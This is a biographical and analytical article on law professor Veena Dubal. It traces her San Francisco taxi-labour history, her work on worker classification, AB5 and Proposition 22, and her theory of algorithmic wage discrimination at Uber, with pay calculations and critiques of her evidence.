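# Veena Dubal: Career and Scholarship from Berkeley to UC Irvine

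## Berkeley training, legal practice and the San Francisco taxi study, to 2015

Veena Dubal is an American law professor who studies how law and technology shape insecure work, chiefly taxi driving and ride-hail (car trips booked through apps such as Uber or Lyft). She teaches at the University of California, Irvine, and is general counsel of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association and union of US academics. The first article listed in her 2026 Law and Society Association profile, *Get to know LSA Board Trustee Veena Dubal!*, is about "algorithmic wage discrimination", her term for paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that change and draw on detailed data.

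### Worker status and ethnography

Much of her work concerns the distinction in US law between employees and independent contractors. Employees work under an employer's direction and are covered by most worker protections, including the minimum wage, overtime pay, unemployment insurance, workers' compensation for injuries on the job, and the right to bargain through a union. The law treats independent contractors as small businesses selling a service, with no minimum wage and no protected right to bargain. Contractors who agree among themselves on a price may break antitrust law, because it treats them as competing firms.

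Misclassification means treating a worker as an independent contractor when the law makes that worker an employee. A signed contract does not settle the worker's status. Boards and courts look at the working relationship, especially at how far the company controls how the work is done, and they can disagree about the same person. *The Drive to Precarity* (Dubal 2017) recounts that California agencies repeatedly found individual San Francisco taxi drivers to be employees for purposes of workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union rights, ruled in 1979 and again in 1989 that the city's taxi drivers were contractors. A company can therefore misclassify a driver under one law and classify the same driver correctly under another.

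Dubal's other main method is ethnography, which involves observing people over a long period and talking with them, often while taking part in their activities. It is good for learning how a rule works in practice and what reasons people give for what they do. Forty-five interviews can establish that drivers hold a certain view and how its parts fit together, but they cannot show what share of drivers hold it, and the answer may depend on where the researcher meets them.

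### Degrees and legal practice

According to her UC Irvine School of Law curriculum vitae, Veena Dubal earned a BA in international relations from Stanford in 2003 and a JD from Berkeley in 2006. She held a Fulbright fellowship for research in India in 2007–08 and a Fulbright award for Hindi and Urdu. In 2008 she joined the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights law organization in San Francisco, as a Berkeley Law Foundation fellow, and she worked there as a staff attorney from 2009 to 2012. Two lawyers' associations gave her awards in 2009, one of which named her public interest attorney of the year. She completed a PhD in Jurisprudence and Social Policy at Berkeley in 2014.

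As a lawyer, Dubal founded a project for taxi workers and represented Muslim Americans in civil rights cases, according to UC Law San Francisco's faculty biography, *Veena Dubal*. Much of the public record of her practice concerns the civil rights work, particularly a dispute over the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force, in which local police officers work with federal agents. San Francisco's police joined the task force in 2002 under a written guarantee that their officers would follow the city's own rules. In 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Asian Law Caucus learned that a secret 2007 agreement had replaced the guarantee. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *In San Francisco*, the change removed civilian oversight of intelligence work and safeguards against intrusive tactics.

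Dubal was by then an attorney in the Caucus's national security and civil rights program. She said in a statement published by the ACLU of Northern California that the FBI "is investigating innocent Americans" and that she worried about wasting limited local resources. The city had already held a hearing in September 2010 on the profiling of Arab, Middle Eastern, Muslim and South Asian residents. The San Francisco Human Rights Commission's resulting report, *Community Concerns of Surveillance, Racial and Religious Profiling* (2011), acknowledges her and two Caucus colleagues among its contributors. In June 2012 a coalition of 79 organizations won a city ordinance that requires officers on the task force to follow San Francisco and California law. In *Safe San Francisco Civil Rights Ordinance*, Bargzie (2015), another Caucus attorney, cautioned that the ordinance's strength depended on enforcement,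 beginning with a mandatory annual report. The police department later suspended its participation in the task force, and the ACLU of Northern California and its partners welcomed the decision.

Dubal's first law journal article, *The Demise of Community Policing?*, published in the *Asian American Law Journal* in 2012, dealt with the same field. It examines how federal surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001 affected local police work. Community policing relies on residents talking to the officers in their neighborhood, and people who expect their words to reach the FBI have a reason to keep quiet. She returned to the subject in a 2013 lecture at Berkeley, presenting the San Francisco campaign as a case of lawyers using local government to resist the FBI. Taxi drivers had been using the same city government for their own ends since 1913.

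The taxi project became the subject of her doctorate, according to UC Law San Francisco. She observed drivers for her fieldwork from 2010 to 2013, and for part of that time she was also an attorney at the organization where she had founded the project. That must have helped with access. It also meant she was not a neutral party in the drivers' disputes, and she has not presented herself as one.

### From a daily wage to a daily lease

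Two works came out of the research. Dubal wrote her dissertation, *Driving Freedom, Navigating Neoliberalism*, under the legal scholar Catherine Albiston. Berkeley's repository gives that title; *Wage Slave or Entrepreneur?*, which sometimes appears in its place, is her 2017 article on driver status. *The Drive to Precarity*, also from 2017, is a history of a century of paid driving in San Francisco. For it, Dubal drew on newspapers, union archives, forty-five in-depth interviews with taxi workers, and more than a thousand hours spent with them at regulatory hearings, advocacy meetings and the airport lot where cabs wait. Hearings and advocacy meetings attract drivers with a cause, and including the airport lot partly corrects for this.

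The history starts in 1910, when the city's cab drivers earned a 20 percent commission and bought their own gasoline, conditions a ride-hail driver would recognize. Their union, the Chauffeurs' Union, struck for three weeks that year and won free gasoline and a twelve-hour day. It then sought help from the city, which was unusual for the time. The city had begun capping fares in 1913 to protect passengers, and the union argued that the cap left drivers on commission unable to make a living without tips. The city's supervisors eventually agreed to intervene, reasoning that because they set the fares and the cabs waited on public property, they were entitled to a say in how the companies treated their drivers. By October 1919, drivers earned a wage of $5 for an eight-hour day, and all of them belonged to the union.

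The other half of the arrangement was a limit on the number of cabs. With fewer cabs to share the passengers, each driver takes in more. San Francisco restricted the number of taxis by ordinance in 1929 and over the next few years introduced medallions, which are city permits to put a taxi on the street, separate from the license a person needs to drive one. It added a minimum fare in 1931. During the Depression, taxis multiplied in other American cities and drivers' incomes collapsed, but Dubal argues that conditions in San Francisco stayed tolerable. This contrast is the nearest thing the study has to a control group, although her evidence for San Francisco is fairly thin. It consists of a lack of strike reports in the press and an interview with a driver who is also a historian of the trade.

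Dubal dates the beginning of the end of secure work to the 1950s, whereas most accounts date the end to new business models in the 1970s. In the 1950s, she argues, regulators became less willing to intervene and the union drew close to Yellow Cab, the largest company. In 1964 a one-year contract went through although drivers had voted against it, 347 to 297. Around 1970 the union backed Yellow Cab when the company suspended twenty-seven drivers over long hair and beards. So when the companies came up with a different way of paying drivers, many were unwilling to follow the union's advice.

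Under the new system, leasing, the driver rents the cab for a shift at a fixed price and keeps the fares instead of drawing a wage. City officials had called the practice illegal in 1950, but by the early 1970s the three largest companies after Yellow Cab were offering it at $20 to $22 a shift. In January 1972, a driver told the *San Francisco Examiner* that Yellow Cab guaranteed him $16 however little he brought in, while a leased cab would cost him $20 a day. The table is based on his figures and excludes tips, gasoline, benefits and the company's other costs.

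| Fares in the shift | Driver on the $16 guarantee | Driver on a $20 lease | Company's share under the guarantee | Company's share under the lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $16 | loses $10 | loses $6 | $20 |
| $36 | $16, plus any commission | $16 | $20, less any commission | $20 |
| $60 | $16, plus any commission | $40 | $44, less any commission | $20 |

On the bad shift, the lease leaves the driver $26 worse off and the company $26 better off. On the good shift, the driver does very well under the lease, which is why the offer appealed. The *Examiner*'s driver also pointed out that he had no reason to hide fares on a lease ("I'm not going to cheat myself, am I?"), whereas a driver on wages could pocket fares he never wrote down.

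Leasing did not at first make drivers contractors. In 1972 lease drivers still had union representation, $54.50 a month toward health and welfare, and $2.80 a day toward a pension. The collapse of Yellow Cab in 1976 changed their status. The company blamed labor costs, but Dubal blames its parent, Westgate California, for draining its profits. Yellow Cab reopened as a cooperative of medallion holders, who leased cabs to about 600 other drivers and insisted that those drivers were independent contractors. In March 1979 the labor board agreed, finding that under the lease the company had too little control over the work to count as an employer, and the union lost its right to bargain for the drivers. Joe Tracy, who drove at the time, told Dubal that the companies called everyone in to sign a paper and that "there was nothing that changed, except you signed a document."

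By then a day lease at Yellow Cab cost $27, and drivers were paying about another $13 a shift. A driver had to take in about $40 in fares before earning anything, and one who took in $30 lost about $10. The company still carried some risk, since under the usual lease it paid for commercial insurance and repairs while the driver paid for gasoline, but the driver now bore all the risk of a slow day.

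Dubal suggests that the shift to leasing could have been slower, or might never have happened, had drivers felt more loyalty to the union. As evidence that drivers distrusted the union at the time of the choice, she cites interviews, conducted some forty years later, with two men who had worked under it in the 1970s. Cab companies across the country had been experimenting with leases since 1947, when Congress excluded contractors from union rights, and the San Francisco firms were short of money. She also concedes that the record does not show why the city stopped objecting to leases. The order of events in her history is well documented, but the weight she gives to each cause is more a matter of judgment.

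### What drivers made of their status

After 1979, drivers without a union in effect continued to bargain with city hall. A group of six founded the Alliance in 1984 and got a plan for almost 300 new medallions cut to 41. In 1998 its successor, the United Taxicab Workers, won a cap on lease prices, averaging $83.50 a shift, in a compromise under which the city issued 300 more medallions. The group also defended Proposition K, a local measure of the late 1970s that barred the sale of medallions and reserved new ones for working drivers. Drivers waited about fifteen years for a medallion, which in 2008 brought its holder about $2,500 a month from a company that leased the cab to another driver. Drivers called the medallion their pension, but other drivers paid for it through their lease fees, so people doing the same job could have quite different interests.

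Drivers also disagreed about their employment status. Many activists wanted to be employees again. Ruach Graffis, who helped to found the Alliance, complained of having to fight for everything in public "because we can't have a union because we can't have a contract". But Dubal reports in her dissertation that many immigrant drivers embraced contractor status. It gave legal backing to their view of themselves as upwardly mobile entrepreneurs, and they valued its freedom even when the pay and conditions were poor. She also connects this with masculinity, arguing that driving for oneself restored a kind of working-class manhood that had faded along with older forms of industrial work.

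Dubal concluded from this that lawsuits to turn contractors back into employees are ineffective because they ignore what the workers want, a view at odds with most labor law scholarship of the time. She looked instead to worker centers, which support low-wage workers outside the framework of union law.

Dubal's historical account offers some support. In 1990 and 1991, the United Taxicab Workers petitioned for a local rule to guarantee drivers employee rights, but did not collect enough signatures. The group's founders were all white and US-born, while a growing share of drivers were immigrants. The petition is not conclusive evidence, because fear of the companies or weak organization could also explain why it failed.

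Other episodes fit less well. In 1979 about 300 drivers picketed Yellow Cab to demand employee status, and one of them, Bill Williams, said that his children had lost their health insurance. These drivers had once had the benefits of employment, which many who started later had not. In the 1990s drivers sued the three main companies for misclassification, with Joe Tracy as lead plaintiff, and won after five years. The ruling gave them a claim to workers' compensation and unemployment insurance and stopped the companies from demanding security deposits. Dubal adds that many drivers were afraid to use their new rights. Still, the United Taxicab Workers invoked the ruling each time Yellow Cab tried to bring deposits back, and in 2016 another company, Luxor, tried to have it rescinded and failed. "Ineffective" seems too strong a word for the suit, even if it left the drivers without a union.

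The taxi trade changed while Dubal was studying it. In 2010 the city reversed Proposition K's policy and began selling medallions to drivers for $250,000, with 5 percent down. By early 2012, Dubal recalls in *A Brief History of the Gig*, drivers were complaining at meetings about "bandit tech cabs", private cars that picked up hotel guests through an app, and one man thought he had made 20 percent less than usual that week. She used the drivers' phrase in an August 2013 newspaper article that called on regulators to enforce the law. A month later the California Public Utilities Commission legalized the app companies, with no limit on fares or on the number of cars. Drivers for these companies supplied the car, insurance and repairs, so they also bore costs that leasing companies had covered for taxi drivers. By May 2016, 766 medallion holders were trying to sell, and there were almost no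 buyers.

Dubal spent 2014–15 as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research. She had already begun fieldwork among Uber drivers when she joined the law faculty of UC Hastings in San Francisco in 2015.

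## UC Hastings, 2015 to 2022: driver status, AB5 and Proposition 22

Dubal was an associate professor at UC Hastings for five years. From 2019 she advised students who specialized in work law. The school made her a full professor in 2020 and gave her a research chair, according to her curriculum vitae. In 2017 she published three articles. One was the history of the San Francisco taxi trade, and the other two dealt with worker status in general and the lawsuits over it. By then, Uber and Lyft had turned a dispute about a few thousand cab drivers into one about hundreds of thousands of people.

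### Status and lawsuits

*Wage Slave or Entrepreneur?*, published in the *California Law Review*, is half history and half ethnography. In the historical half, Dubal argues that the distinction between employees and contractors is more recent than lawyers assume, and that the tests for it reflect "evolving political and cultural philosophies about work" more than any fixed rule. Her dissertation had already traced the distinction back to the New Deal.

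The case law of the 1940s gives her some support. In 1944 the US Supreme Court held that men who sold newspapers on the streets of Los Angeles were employees under federal union law, basing its decision on the law's purpose. Congress rejected that approach in 1947. That same year, the Court considered the status of truck drivers who delivered coal. Five justices thought the drivers were contractors, three thought on the same record that they were employees, and one wanted to send the case back. This disagreement suggests that judges' ideas about work partly determine the outcome. But the distinction between employees and contractors isn't entirely arbitrary, since hardly anyone disputes the status of a waged factory worker or a plumber with her own customers.

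The second half reports how workers understood the two categories, based on fieldwork in the San Francisco taxi industry, according to a 2016 conference abstract, *Wage Slave or Entrepreneur?* Dubal found that the labels had acquired a social meaning of their own and often hindered collective action, because drivers who saw themselves as businessmen struggled to organize with drivers who wanted to be employees. But medallion holders and lease drivers also had conflicting financial interests, and it is hard to tell from the fieldwork how much of the division was due to those interests rather than the labels.

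In her Wisconsin article, *Winning the Battle, Losing the War?*, Dubal (2017) examined what happens after workers win misclassification suits and argued that they are often left little better off. This is partly because a court rules on a particular contract in past years, so the company can pay for those years and write a different contract.

Drivers for FedEx Ground, the parcel delivery arm of FedEx, supplied their own trucks and signed agreements that called them contractors. FedEx told them what to wear and how their trucks should look, and its managers planned workloads to fill a day of nine and a half to eleven hours. In *Alexander v. FedEx Ground Package System Inc* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a lower court and found that the California drivers were employees despite the agreements. Judge Stephen Trott added that labeling the drivers contractors did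 not make them so.

FedEx responded that it had since strengthened the agreement, and announced new contracts in California, Oregon, Washington and Nevada. It described its California contractors as more than 550 businesses with average revenue of nearly $500,000. Under the new model, FedEx deals only with companies that run several routes and hire the drivers themselves, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Independent Contractors and Joint Employment Doctrine* (2026). Dubal later wrote that FedEx had made the change to avoid both employer status and a possible union, and that the change had "dire consequences for workers".

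FedEx Ground paid more than $450 million in 2015 and 2016 to settle drivers' suits, according to FreightWaves' *Lawsuit could launch different type of legal battle between FedEx Ground, contractors*. About $228 million of that was for the California case, shared among some 2,300 drivers, or close to $100,000 each before lawyers' fees. It is hard to say those drivers lost. The case better supports the narrower point that back pay for one group of drivers did not give the next group jobs with FedEx. The dispute over control has also spread to the new contracting companies, one of which sued FedEx, alleging that the promised independence was false and that FedEx controlled it like an employee. Drivers' lawyers now argue about joint employment, the doctrine under which two companies can both be a worker's employer.

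Ride-hail suits from the same period ended similarly. In 2017, a judge approved Lyft's $27 million settlement with its California drivers, who remained contractors.

With two political scientists, Dubal also asked why legislators had left the question to the courts. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017) called the outcome a failure to regulate in *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, and developed the argument in *Perspectives on Politics* in 2018. In their account, Uber first ignored the taxi rules and then obtained separate, lighter ones, partly by mobilizing riders and drivers to lobby for it. Drivers had no organization strong enough to speak for them independently, so they took their complaints about pay and status to plaintiffs' lawyers, who had had little success by then.

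### *Dynamex* and the ABC test

Drivers' prospects in court improved in April 2018 with a ruling in a case against Dynamex, a same-day delivery company. Dynamex had employed its California drivers until 2004, when it converted them all to contractors to save money. The drivers then had to supply their own vehicles and pay for fuel, tolls, insurance and Dynamex shirts. Charles Lee, who had made deliveries for the company on 15 days, sued in 2005.

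In the Supreme Court of California's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), the court presumed that a worker is an employee and put the burden of proof on the company. To treat the worker as a contractor, the company must prove all three of the following:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
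- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

If any one of them is not met, the worker is an employee. To illustrate part B, the court said that a plumber called in to fix a shop's leak works outside the shop's usual business, while a cake decorator who regularly works for a bakery works within the bakery's. Part C requires that the worker has actually set up a business, not just that the company allows the worker to serve other customers. The older California test weighed many factors together, which made results hard to predict and let companies arrange the details in their favor.

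The California Supreme Court's decision cites Dubal's *Wage Slave or Entrepreneur?* in footnote 20, for the observation that people frequently sort the various tests into three families: common law tests of control, the federal "economic reality" test, and the ABC test. In choosing the ABC test, the judges drew on a New Jersey ruling, a 2015 law review article and David Weil's book *The Fissured Workplace*. UC Law SF's *Professor Veena Dubal's Work Plays Role in California Supreme Court Ruling* gives her some credit for the decision, but its headline suggests a larger role than the footnote supports.

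One passage in the *Dynamex* opinion bears on her taxi research. The court reasoned that some workers will always be willing to give up the protection of wage law and, if the law lets them, will displace the workers who need it. By that reasoning, many immigrant cab drivers' preference for contractor status is no reason to treat them as contractors. Dubal had taken the same preference as a reason to doubt lawsuits over status. After the decision, she sounded more hopeful about litigation. "It's gonna take a lot of lawsuits," she told the school's news service, and she predicted a surge of them because the law was now so favorable to employees.

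The decision upheld the drivers' right to sue as a class, but it applied the new test only to California's wage orders, which set rules on minimum pay, hours and breaks. Claims for fuel and tolls that fell outside those orders stayed under the older test.

### AB5 and its critics

AB5, introduced by Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez, put the ABC test into statute and extended it to most of the state's labor code and to unemployment insurance. Dubal was one of 75 professors who wrote to the legislature supporting the bill and urging legislators not to exempt Uber and Lyft. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2019, and it took effect in January 2020.

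Dubal campaigned for AB5, a law on driver status, although she had called lawsuits over status ineffective. The law addressed one of her objections by allowing the state attorney general and the lawyers of large cities to seek court orders against companies, so a case no longer had to end in a payment to past drivers. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as contractors. He rejected Uber's argument that driving was outside its usual business because it was a technology platform. As Dubal pointed out, the two companies then considered FedEx's solution of making drivers the employees of other businesses. Her other objection, that reformers ignored what many drivers wanted, applied to AB5 as much as to any lawsuit over status.

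Freelancers were among AB5's angriest opponents. The law exempted many professions, but it initially limited freelance writers to 35 pieces a year for any one outlet. In December 2019, Vox Media ended its arrangements with about 200 California freelancers who wrote for its sports sites. The legislature dropped the limit in September 2020. Even Monthly Review's *Manipulations of Freedom*, a fierce attack on the app companies, concedes that AB5 "had issues from the outset".

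Others object to reclassification itself. The Dispatch's *Collateral Damage in the War on ‘Gig Work’* uses California's experience to argue that such rules are costly and miss their aim. Economists at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, reported in 2024 that self-employment had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations AB5 covered, and total employment by about 4 percent. If contractors had just become employees, total employment should not have fallen. But the law took effect less than three months before the first pandemic lockdown, and the pandemic may have hurt the covered occupations more than the exempt ones.

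For ride-hail, the main objection concerned flexibility. Most drivers work part-time. Jacobin's *Why the Gig Economy Won’t Call Workers Employees* (2026) cites a survey by the economist Jonathan Gruber in which 45 percent of Uber drivers earned less than $5,000 from all app jobs. In any three-month period, only 22 percent worked more than twenty hours a week for four weeks running. These are shares of drivers, and the shares of hours driven could be quite different. If 22 percent of drivers worked 35 hours a week and the rest worked 8, the first group would do about 55 percent of the hours.

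Dubal replied that employment does not require fixed schedules. The Supreme Court of California made the same point in *Dynamex*, noting that a business may let workers choose their hours and decline assignments while still treating them as employees. Levine's *Yale Law Journal* essay, *Gig-Economy Myths and Missteps*, traces the belief that employment requires fixed schedules to corporate propaganda.

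Drivers could lose some freedom over their hours without any law requiring it. A company that owes wages for waiting time has a reason to restrict who logs in and when, whereas one that pays only for trips loses little by having too many drivers logged in. After New York City introduced a minimum pay formula in 2019 that took idle time into account, Lyft and then Uber began locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low.

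Opponents of AB5 attacked Dubal online as the hidden author of the bill, although Gonzalez had written it and the test came from the court. CNET reported in August 2020 that Dubal had faced sustained harassment, and that a research firm working for the app companies' ballot campaign had used California's public records law to request her correspondence from UC Hastings. Such requests are lawful, and a public university has to answer them. But this one was also a warning to other academics, whether or not the campaign meant it that way, because the campaign was about to spend a record sum. It is less clear who was behind the online abuse.

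### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart were among the backers of Proposition 22, a ballot measure to make app-based drivers contractors regardless of the ABC test and give them a limited set of benefits in exchange. Recruiting News Network's *Employee, Independent Contractor or Hybrid* puts the campaign's spending at more than $200 million, the most for any ballot measure in the state's history. The measure passed in November 2020 with nearly 59 percent of the vote.

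Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for engaged time, the time between accepting a trip and finishing it. At California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50, the guaranteed rate is $19.80 an hour. A driver who is logged in for eight hours and engaged for five is guaranteed $99, or $12.38 an hour. An employee on the minimum wage would get $132 for the same shift.

| Engaged hours in an eight-hour shift | Guaranteed pay | Per hour logged in |
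|---|---|---|
| 4 | $79.20 | $9.90 |
| 5 | $99.00 | $12.38 |
| 6 | $118.80 | $14.85 |
| 7 | $138.60 | $17.33 |

The driver has to be engaged for six hours and forty minutes, five-sixths of the shift, before the guarantee matches the ordinary minimum wage. These amounts are minimums that exclude tips, and many drivers earn more. A company owes a top-up only if a driver's earnings over a whole pay period, up to two weeks, fall short, so high earnings on one day can offset low earnings on another.

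Drivers also receive a payment for expenses, originally 30 cents a mile and since adjusted for inflation, but again only for engaged miles. A driver who covers 100 miles in a shift, 60 of them engaged, would receive $18 at the original rate. At the 2021 federal tax allowance for business driving, 56 cents a mile, those 100 miles would cost $56. That allowance includes depreciation and insurance, and a part-time driver who already owns a car would bear some of those costs anyway.

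Estimates of drivers' earnings vary widely. In a 2022 study, Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organization, and the National Equity Atlas, a research project on racial and economic inequality, analyzed records from 55 drivers in late 2021 and calculated that they made $6.20 an hour after subtracting expenses and the value of lost employee benefits. Before the vote on Proposition 22, Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the UC Berkeley Labor Center had calculated that its pay guarantee was worth $5.64 an hour, but that figure is a minimum, not a measure of earnings. A later Labor Center study used trip records to estimate that California ride-hail drivers made roughly $7 an hour before tips. Lyft said in 2024 that its median US driver made about $31 an hour, or $23 after expenses.

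Much of the gap comes from the hours each side counts. Lyft divides by engaged hours and includes tips and bonuses. If its median driver were engaged for five of every eight hours logged in, $23 would become a little over $14 per logged-in hour. The $6.20 figure counts waiting time and also subtracts the value of benefits an employee would have had, which is a real loss but not money taken from a driver's bank account. Different assumptions about the cost per mile explain more of the gap. The sample of 55 drivers, studied by an organization that campaigns for employee status, also can't represent the whole state. The Labor Center's later figure is better evidence that the typical driver earned less than the minimum wage before tips, though the size of the shortfall depends on how car expenses are calculated.

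Dubal responded to the measure in *The New Racial Wage Code*, published in the *Harvard Law & Policy Review* in 2022. She argued that Proposition 22 had created a lower legal wage for a workforce made up largely of immigrants and people of color, and compared it with the New Deal laws that left out farm and domestic workers, many of whom were Black. The comparison is stronger as a description of who bears the cost than as an account of the companies' motive, because they sought contractor status for drivers wherever they operated.

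Opponents also challenged the measure in court, and in August 2021 an Alameda County judge held it unconstitutional, partly because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in March 2023 but struck out a clause restricting the legislature's power to let drivers bargain collectively. In July 2024 the state supreme court unanimously upheld the measure on the workers' compensation question, holding that voters as well as the legislature could legislate on the subject. The Ninth Circuit had rejected Uber's constitutional challenge to AB5 a month earlier, so both laws stand. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law that allows ride-hail drivers to unionize while remaining contractors, a combination San Francisco's cab drivers had lacked since 1979.

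## Algorithmic wage discrimination and the move to UC Irvine, 2022 to 2023

Dubal spent 2022–23 as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. There she wrote *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, posting a draft online on January 23, 2023. The *Columbia Law Review* published the final version in November. She moved from a San Francisco law school to UC Irvine that year, probably between July and November and most likely for the new academic year. A working paper she released in July through the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, still lists her in San Francisco, while the published article lists her at UC Irvine.

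Her earlier articles dealt mainly with whether drivers are employees. This one examines how a company decides what each driver earns, a problem that employee status would not solve by itself.

### How Uber sets a driver's pay

In the published version, Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination broadly. The formulas behind the unequal hourly pay can use data about the individual worker, but also location, supply or demand. She also counts the way a company hands out work. If an app sends one driver three $12 trips in an hour and another driver two, the first earns $36 and the second $24. Drivers spend roughly 40 percent of their time on the job waiting without pay.

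The term "algorithmic wage discrimination" adapts "price discrimination", which means charging each customer the most they will pay. Applied to wages, it would mean paying each worker the least they will accept. Dubal says only that companies "perhaps" do this, and her definition doesn't require it.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, was already working on the same problem. She spoke of "labor price discrimination" in an April 2021 lecture, and her article *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* came out in 2023. Teachout describes five practices: close surveillance that rewards output, game-like prompts, extra pay for approved habits such as exercise, pay that moves with demand, and experiments to find which wage gets the most work. Dubal reduces these to two: basing pay on productivity alone, mostly for employees, and adding supply, demand and personal data to keep labor costs down,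 mostly for contractors. Dubal chose "wage" over "price" partly for a political reason, since Americans broadly accept minimum wages but have long distrusted price controls.

Uber pays this way partly because its drivers are contractors. If it told them when and where to work, it would look like their employer, so it uses money to influence those choices instead. Dubal describes three ways it does this.

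The base fare is the payment for the trip itself. Until 2022, Uber paid California drivers a set rate per mile and per minute, which they could check. It then switched to "upfront fares", where the app offers an amount for the trip without showing how Uber calculated it. Dubal connects the switch with Proposition 22, but Uber made the same change elsewhere that year, so the change evidently didn't require such a law.

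Surge is extra pay for trips in a busy area, and it draws drivers there. Ben, a driver and organizer, told Dubal that one driver might see a surge of 10 while another sees 8. Quests are bonuses for completing a certain number of trips, such as $50 to $200 for a hundred rides in a week. Uber doesn't offer them to everyone or every week, and the amounts vary by driver.

A driver Dubal calls Domingo had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, which he planned to spend on groceries. He waited forty-five minutes for the last ride, at ten at night in a popular area. He thought the app was passing him over for drivers who were further from their bonuses, though he admitted he couldn't verify it. Dubal heard similar complaints from experienced drivers 28 times between 2020 and 2022.

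Chance or low demand could also explain Domingo's wait. If rides arrive at random and the average wait is 15 minutes, about one wait in twenty will last 45 minutes or more, and a driver will remember the one that delayed a bonus. Dubal recorded Domingo's story on May 20, 2020, two months into the Bay Area's first pandemic lockdown. If the night he described was recent, demand was probably very low. To test his suspicion, a researcher would have to compare his wait with those of other drivers nearby at that hour, and only Uber has the data.

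### Eight years among organizing drivers

Dubal began her fieldwork in 2014, after the first protest outside Uber's headquarters, and continued for more than eight years. She spent thousands of hours with Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. She went to their meetings and protests, joined their group calls and text threads, and saw some of them socially. She also took part in their campaigns, speaking at town halls and legislative hearings and talking to journalists and regulators at the drivers' request.

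The drivers Dubal studied complained about low hourly wages, although they were not paid by the hour, and constantly compared themselves with other drivers. Adil, a Syrian refugee supporting a wife and five children, borrowed money to buy a car after seeing screenshots of his friends' earnings. He lived two hours from San Francisco, so he worked there for three days at a time and slept in the car. He was failing to make his rent, but he kept driving because his friends seemed to be doing well and he thought "maybe I can figure it out."

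Derrick, who often worked at San Francisco's airport, had stopped responding to surges. He said the app would show triple fares there when no flights were due, and the surge would vanish once the lot filled with cars. A genuine surge would also end when enough cars arrived. Other drivers warned each other by text about "fake" surges, and Dubal joined one of these threads. Two management scholars, Harish Guda and Upender Subramanian, have proposed that platforms could misreport demand to steer drivers. Their work shows that a company could gain from doing so, but it isn't evidence that Uber did.

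The drivers who depended most on the income often compared the work to gambling, and Dubal calls the process "gamblification". An occasional very good fare keeps drivers going when they are about to quit.

The long fieldwork is good evidence that unpredictable pay leads drivers to work longer to reach a target, blame themselves when they miss it and learn to distrust the information in the app. A one-off survey would probably have missed the text threads. But drivers who attend protests are likely to be unhappier than most, and each sees only his own offers, so he can't tell why he received them or what other drivers were offered. The interviews with Adil and Derrick date from 2016 and 2017, when Uber still paid California drivers a known rate per mile and minute, so neither man's account is evidence about upfront fares.

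### The argument from fair pay

Dubal's case against algorithmic wage discrimination rests largely on what Americans have come to expect of wages. She calls these shared expectations a "moral economy" and finds them in two bodies of law.

Dubal's argument from minimum-wage law begins with judges who opposed minimum wages. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, DC, but Justice George Sutherland wrote that he could understand a law requiring employers to pay in money, at regular intervals, and in fair relation to the value of the work. The Court had earlier upheld an Arkansas law that required mining companies to weigh miners' coal before passing it over a screen. The companies had been paying only for the coal that stayed on top. Dubal concludes that even these judges cared about "calculative fairness", the principle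 that a wage should be calculated honestly and predictably, whatever its amount.

The comparison with the coal screen is good but limited, because drivers see an upfront fare before they accept a trip, whereas miners had already dug the coal when it was screened. Drivers can't know how long they will wait for the next offer, so they can't know what they will make in an hour. Calculative fairness therefore applies better to unpaid waiting than to the fare.

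Her second argument starts from the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires employers to pay women and men equally for equal work. Dubal finds a wider principle in it, that people doing the same work for the same company should earn about the same. She argues that Congress wrote only about sex because men's pay at the time was mostly similar. This seems the weaker argument, because US employers may lawfully pay two men differently for the same job, and many have long paid commissions and bonuses. Dubal accepts that variable pay is old, but says the earlier kinds are more transparent. If so, her objection is more to a formula that workers can't see than to unequal pay.

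### Does Uber personalize pay?

In a December 2021 letter, Uber told Worker Info Exchange, a British group that helps drivers obtain their data, that suggestions of variable pricing based on user profiling were "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". Dubal quotes the letter and says there is no way to judge its accuracy.

In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, along with his statement that Uber targets trips according to drivers' preferences and behavior. Both statements could be true if Uber uses personal data to choose which driver sees a trip but not to set the fare. Dubal's definition would also cover that practice.

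Researchers have established that pay varies. Two 2020 studies of Seattle drivers disagreed about the average. Louis Hyman and colleagues at Cornell, whose study Uber and Lyft funded, put typical earnings at about $23 an hour, while James Parrott and Michael Reich, working for the city, put them at $9.74. The estimates differed mainly because the researchers subtracted different shares of the cost of a car. Dubal points out that both studies found wide variation between drivers. For one week, Parrott and Reich found a gap of more than $20 an hour between drivers near the top and bottom of the pay range.

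Such gaps can arise without any personal data. In a 2021 study, Cook, Diamond and colleagues, including Uber's chief economist Jonathan Hall, found that women driving for Uber earned about 7 percent less per hour than men, although neither the pay formula nor the dispatch system used gender. They attributed the gap to where and when people drove, their experience with the app, and men driving faster. At a flat $1 a mile, for example, a driver who covers 20 paid miles in an hour makes $20, while one who covers 18.6 makes $18.60, or 7 percent less.

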